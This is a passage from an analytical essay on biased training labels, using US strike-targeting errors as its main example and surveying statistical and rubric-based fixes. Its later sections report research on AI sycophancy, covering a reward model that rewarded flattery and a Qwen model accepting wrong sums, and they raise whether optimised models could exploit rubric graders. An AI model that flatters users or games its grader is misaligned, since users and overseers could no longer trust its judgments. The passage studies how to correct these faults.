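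The department attributes its disagreements with outside groups partly to planning data and intelligence that those groups don't have. It also says that media reports and interviews can be incomplete or wrong. This is a fair explanation for some of the gap in Yemen, where the Yemen Data Project counted at least 238 civilian deaths and the military was still assessing 15 incidents. It is harder to accept for the boats, because the military hasn't published the intelligence that supposedly settles the disagreement.

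The Pentagon's centre for civilian protection had shrunk from 40 permanent staff to nine by the end of the 2025 fiscal year, Thairath Online reports. If fewer people investigate, they will probably find a smaller share of the mistakes. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in May 2026 that no country does more to minimise civilian harm, according to Airwars.

### Survivors and crews who went free

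After a U.S. strike hit a semi-submersible vessel in October 2025, President Trump promised "detention and prosecution" for the two survivors. Ecuador freed one of them, Andrés Fernando Tufiño, saying it had no evidence of a crime, according to CBS News' *Ecuador releases survivor of U.S. strike on alleged "narco sub"*. Colombia freed the other, Jonathan Obando, for the same reason, according to Colombia Reports' *Colombia releases US drone strike survivor* (2025).

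Neither release proves innocence. According to Baird Maritime's *Ecuador frees survivor of US drug boat strike for "lack of evidence"*, Ecuador's prosecutors said they had received no report of a crime in Ecuadorean territory. Jurisdiction may therefore have mattered as much as evidence. The vessel was also a semi-submersible, which few people use for fishing. But the military apparently had little evidence that a court could use. Responsible Statecraft's *Does the Pentagon even know who its boat strikes are killing?* counts three rescued survivors by June 2026, all freed without charge. It also cites a report that military briefers admitted to members of Congress that they couldn't meet the burden of proof needed to hold such survivors.

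The military's verdicts then faced a larger test off Ecuador. Human Rights Watch's *Ecuadorian Courts Expose Flaws in US High-Seas Arrests* (2026) reports that US forces intercepted and destroyed eight Ecuadorian fishing vessels between 28 August and 16 September 2026. US forces alleged that the vessels were refuelling smugglers' speedboats. The head of Ecuador's armed forces called the fishing vessels "gas stations at sea", according to Nederr's *Juez de Ecuador libera a 28 tripulantes de barcos bombardeados por EEUU*. An agreement with Ecuador barred US forces from blowing up boats with people on board, so they took the crews off first.

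In October a judge declared 32 of the crew members innocent because prosecutors couldn't prove the crime, according to El Imparcial's *Jueza de Ecuador declara inocentes a 32 pescadores cuyos barcos fueron hundidos* (2026). By mid-November 110 of the 160 crew members were free without charge, according to Ecuadorinmediato's *Human Rights Watch reporta que 110 pescadores interceptados por Estados Unidos* (2026). *'Utterly innocent'* (Prager, 2026) puts the total at nearly 200 men and cites a *New York Times* report of 1 December that all of them had been freed.

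The Cuenca Dispatch cautions that the release of 28 of the men doesn't establish that no crime occurred. The forces had sunk the vessels, along with any unusual fuel tanks that might have supported the charge. Suppose that prosecutors would fail against every innocent crew, and against 60 per cent of guilty crews because the evidence is on the seabed. A release would then lower the probability of guilt only from 50 to about 38 per cent.

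Eight releases are more informative than one if the cases failed independently. In that case, if all eight crews were guilty, the chance that every one would go free is 0.6⁸, or about 1.7 per cent. If the cases all failed for one reason, such as American reluctance to share intelligence with Ecuadorian courts, eight releases are little more informative than one. The releases are still the best outside check on the campaign's judgements so far, and they were possible because the agreement kept the men alive.

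### Selective labels

Kleinberg and colleagues faced a milder version of this difficulty in their study of bail. They could observe whether a released defendant returned to court, but not whether a jailed defendant would have. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem because the judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

Let R be 1 when someone later learns the truth about a case. A developer can use those cases to estimate P(Y = 1 | x, R = 1), but wants P(Y = 1 | x). The two are equal only if, among cases with the same cues x, the chance of learning the truth does not depend on what the truth is.

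In a hypothetical case, 100 boats look the same on video, and 60 of them carry drugs. Commanders who have seen the video and heard intercepted calls strike 50 boats, 45 of which carry drugs. The Coast Guard searches the other 50 and finds drugs on 15. Anyone who learned only from the searches would conclude that 30 per cent of such boats carry drugs, when the true figure is 60 per cent.

Relying on complaints, by contrast, overstates the error rate. If relatives persuade investigators to look at six of the 50 strikes, including all five on harmless boats, then 83 per cent of the investigated strikes were mistakes, compared with 10 per cent of all 50.

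The bail study could compare lenient and strict judges because they see similar defendants. What happens after lenient judges release people is evidence of what would have happened if strict judges had released the people they jailed. When a missile destroys a boat, nobody can ever observe what would have happened if it had been let pass. Cautious commanders might provide evidence about such boats, as lenient judges do about jailed defendants, but only if someone boards the boats they let pass.

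The direct solution is for the military to randomly select some of the boats it has decided to strike and have the Coast Guard board them instead. A hundred boardings would measure precision to within about eight percentage points if the true figure were 80 per cent. On land, the same experiment would require sending soldiers on raids, which puts them at risk.

### Test cases and sceptical reviewers

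Where there are no random checks, a developer can mix cases with known answers into the analysts' ordinary work. Airport X-ray systems do something similar when they insert the image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag and record whether the screener notices. This measures how often screeners miss a weapon. To measure false positives, an armed force would need video of people who resemble fighters but are known not to be, such as bodyguards, wedding parties or traders.

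Test cases can expose both random and systematic errors, but only for the cues they contain. An analyst who marks 12 of 40 armed but harmless groups as hostile has an observed false-positive rate of 30 per cent for that pattern, and the true rate could plausibly be from 18 to 45 per cent. Six yes-or-no cues make 64 possible patterns, so testing 40 harmless cases of each would require 2,560 clips. A developer would have to concentrate on the patterns that lead to the most strikes. Once the error rate is known, somebody must still retrain the analysts or adjust the labels.

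A second reviewer might catch mistakes without knowing what the person actually intended. After the Kabul strike, Lieutenant General Sami Said recommended that strike teams include someone whose job is to question their conclusions. Such a reviewer could ask who else would fill containers with water, or why else armed men might travel together at night.

In the earlier example of 100 armed groups in pickups, overseers marked 70, of which 10 were hostile and 60 harmless. If a reviewer finds convincing innocent explanations for 45 of the harmless groups but wrongly clears two of the hostile ones, eight hostile and 15 harmless groups remain marked. Precision rises from 14 to 35 per cent, but two more hostile groups are missed. If the reviewer instead clears three-quarters of both kinds, fewer groups are marked but precision stays at 14 per cent. The instruction to look for innocent explanations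 therefore helps only if the reviewer can tell plausible explanations from implausible ones.

This repair is meant to correct systematic errors of interpretation, not errors caused by blurred video. The reviewer should also see the video before hearing the first verdict, unlike the drone crew in Uruzgan.

### Statistical noise correction

When errors are random, a developer can leave the labels alone and correct the model's output. Rearranging the earlier formula for labels with constant error rates gives

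P(Y = 1 | x) = (P(L = 1 | x) − f) / (1 − f − m)

where f is again the rate of false positives and m the rate of misses. This worked for the district in which overseers made mistakes regardless of anyone's behaviour.

It fails if the error rates depend on the cues. Suppose that across all their cases, overseers wrongly mark 5 per cent of harmless groups and miss 20 per cent of hostile ones. They mark 70 per cent of armed groups in pickups, so the correction gives

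(0.70 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.20) ≈ 0.87.

The true probability is 0.10. The correction raised an estimate that was already much too high, because it treats the overseers as equally reliable about every kind of group. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) makes the general point that such methods rely on strong assumptions about how bias enters the labels.

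With the right rates for this pattern, two-thirds for false positives and zero for misses, the same formula gives 0.10. Staged test cases could supply those rates even though they can't show how common fighters are in a real district, so the two repairs work better together. But the result is sensitive to small errors in the rates. If the tests put the false-positive rate at 0.60 instead of 0.67, which could easily happen with a sample of 40 clips, the corrected probability is 0.25.

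### Recording observations instead of intent

Another option is for analysts to record only what they see, such as a vehicle turning west or three figures carrying long objects, and leave inferences about intent to a later stage. In Uruzgan this would have preserved the turn away from Khod, which the final verdict left out. It would remove errors of interpretation from the labels but not errors of perception, so the Uruzgan crew would still have recorded rifles that didn't exist.

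The main objection comes from an experiment on ordinary rules. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues had two groups label images and online comments. One group said whether certain factual features were present, such as whether a dog looked aggressive. The other read the rule, such as a ban on aggressive dogs in an apartment building, and said whether the case broke it. The factual labels implied more violations, by about 8 per cent for a school dress code and 20 per cent for the dogs, and models trained on them over-predicted violations.

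People probably allow for borderline cases when they know they are enforcing a rule, but not when they are only ticking features. Something similar could happen with surveillance if a developer used a fixed rule to turn observations into verdicts. If three cues each appear independently in 10 per cent of harmless groups, a rule that marks any group with at least one cue will mark 27 per cent of harmless groups.

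But the experiment doesn't show that analysts should go back to recording intent. For a dress code, it's reasonable to define the right answer as whatever people who know the rule decide after careful thought. Hostility is a fact about the people in the truck, and an analyst can be wrong about it even after careful thought. The better lesson is that a developer needs cases where the intent is known to learn how observations relate to it, instead of assuming a rule. The objection is stronger for a term like "affiliated", which someone has to define before anyone can apply it.

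### Replacing the expert's label

Sometimes a developer can train on an outcome instead of an expert's judgment. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues did this with knee X-rays in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021). Black patients report more knee pain than white patients, even when radiologists grade their arthritis as equally severe. Doctors developed the usual grading system in the 1950s from studies of white British patients.

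Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from X-rays how much pain patients reported, rather than the grade a radiologist would give. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9 per cent of the difference in pain between black and white patients, and the network's scores for 43 per cent. Some causes of pain that the grades missed were therefore visible in the X-rays, and a network trained to copy the radiologists would not have been rewarded for detecting them.

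This repair can remove a systematic error that every expert shares, which a second radiologist or a larger archive could not. It works because the patients could say how much their knees hurt. In surveillance, the nearest equivalents are the results of raids and boardings, which bring back the selective-labels problem. Captured men also have reasons to lie, while patients in a research study had little to gain from inventing pain.

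A badly chosen outcome can introduce its own bias. Isley and colleagues cite an algorithm that predicted patients' future healthcare costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. White patients cost more than equally sick black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care black patients needed. An agency that replaced analysts' verdicts with "later appeared on a target list" would make the same kind of mistake, since other analysts write the list.

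### Rubrics and constrained signs

If better labels aren't available, a developer can limit what the model is able to learn from bad ones. Isley and colleagues tested this with 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, from 4 to 20 points, as the truth, then created biased labels by adding b points on average to men's scores and subtracting b from women's.

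An ordinary model read the applications through embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent a text. Isley and colleagues measured its bias by changing the names, pronouns and other signs of gender in an application and comparing the predicted scores. Their theory predicts a male advantage of

−0.67 + 2b × 0.912.

The 0.912 measures how strongly the embeddings reveal gender, with 1 as the maximum. The −0.67 is an advantage for women that appeared even with accurate labels, apparently because the embeddings did not capture some relevant qualifications. With b = 1, men gain about 1.2 points, and the measured bias matched the theory almost exactly. With b = 2.5, hardly any women were among the top fifth of applicants.

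Removing the signs of gender from the applications wasn't enough, because a model given one redacted application from a random man and one from a random woman could still pick out the man's 81 per cent of the time. So Isley and colleagues replaced the embeddings with a rubric of 396 measures that admissions officers considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses. A language model scored each application on these measures. The new predictions showed almost no gender bias at any value of b, and the applicants they ranked highest had better true scores.

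The models with embeddings predicted the biased labels better than the rubric did, but they predicted the true scores less accurately. A developer who compared them on held-out labels would again have made the wrong choice.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, applied the idea to reward models. They turned the document that Anthropic uses to describe how its Claude models should behave into 329 rubric items and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scored each answer on every item, and the reward was a weighted sum:

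r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉.

The reward's weights were fitted to preferences expressed by language models. One version of the reward also prevented desirable behaviours from having negative weights and undesirable behaviours from having positive ones.

The weights revealed a fault in the reward fitted to the preferences of the model Gemma. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, had a positive weight, although the document explicitly discourages it. Gaebler and colleagues replaced that weight with a penalty and trained the models on the answers that scored highest. The models' ratings of a poem or an argument then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. Because agreement can be sincere, the grader scored sycophancy by comparing each answer with new answers to the same request without the user's opinion.

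In a second test, Gaebler and colleagues flipped some preferences so that they favoured stereotypical job recommendations for men and women. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the models trained with them, and it spread to film recommendations. With the rubric, the recommendations changed little however many preferences were flipped. They were similarly stable without the sign constraints, so the stability came mainly from the choice of features.

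These results are encouraging for correcting biases that depend on something the rubric leaves out. Gender wasn't among the admissions measures, and the reward rubric could record that an answer treated men and women differently but not whom it favoured. The analysts in the documented strikes, however, misread weapons, routes and companions, which any sensible rubric for hostility would include. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that biased labels can still distort the weights on legitimate features.

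Sign constraints could help a little. If a linear model has a single weight for "moving towards troops", and that weight can only raise the score, then moving away can't raise it too. That would rule out the Uruzgan crew's reasoning about the turn west. But somebody still has to choose the right sign, and the obvious choice, that carrying a rifle raises the score, is wrong where fighters hide their rifles.

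Gaebler and colleagues also selected answers from a fixed set instead of letting a model search for new ones that would score well. They leave open whether a more strongly optimised model would learn to exploit the rubric or the language model that applies it.

### Describing the evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, which proposes telling a model how good the oversight behind each label was, reports two small experiments.

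In the first experiment, the researchers trained the model Llama-3.1-8B on political articles written from four perspectives, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each article was preceded by a request that named its perspective. The researchers then asked the model for "unbiased" writing, a label that had not appeared in training. In the second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B judged whether a user's answer to a simple sum was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned s, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 representing how easily the evaluator was swayed. The researchers told the model the value of s during training and set s to zero in the test.

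Each experiment had two comparisons, one without labels and one with randomly shuffled labels, to rule out gains that came only from the extra words in the request.

| Training | Even-handed political answers | Wrongly accepted sums | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No description of the evaluator | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
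| Correct descriptions | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Correct descriptions of systematic errors clearly helped in both experiments. But the political model was still less even-handed than before it was trained on any biased articles. Its results may also look better than they should, because the grader was a language model from the same family as the one that wrote the articles. The gain on sums was unreliable. The model learned to follow the description in six of nine training runs and stayed as sycophantic as the original model in the other three.

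The arithmetic task was also an easy test. Whenever s was below 1, the honest answer received a higher reward than the sycophantic one, and the model had seen many such cases. But an archive of strikes may contain no cases in which an analyst read a cue correctly.

An agency could still record how many minutes of video each analyst had seen, whether they had the radio intercepts and how far they were from the fighting, then ask the model for the verdict of someone with better information. This might correct mistakes that grow with haste or distance, if the archive includes analysts who worked under different conditions. It would do less to correct a habit that the whole unit shares, because the agency can't record a habit it hasn't noticed.
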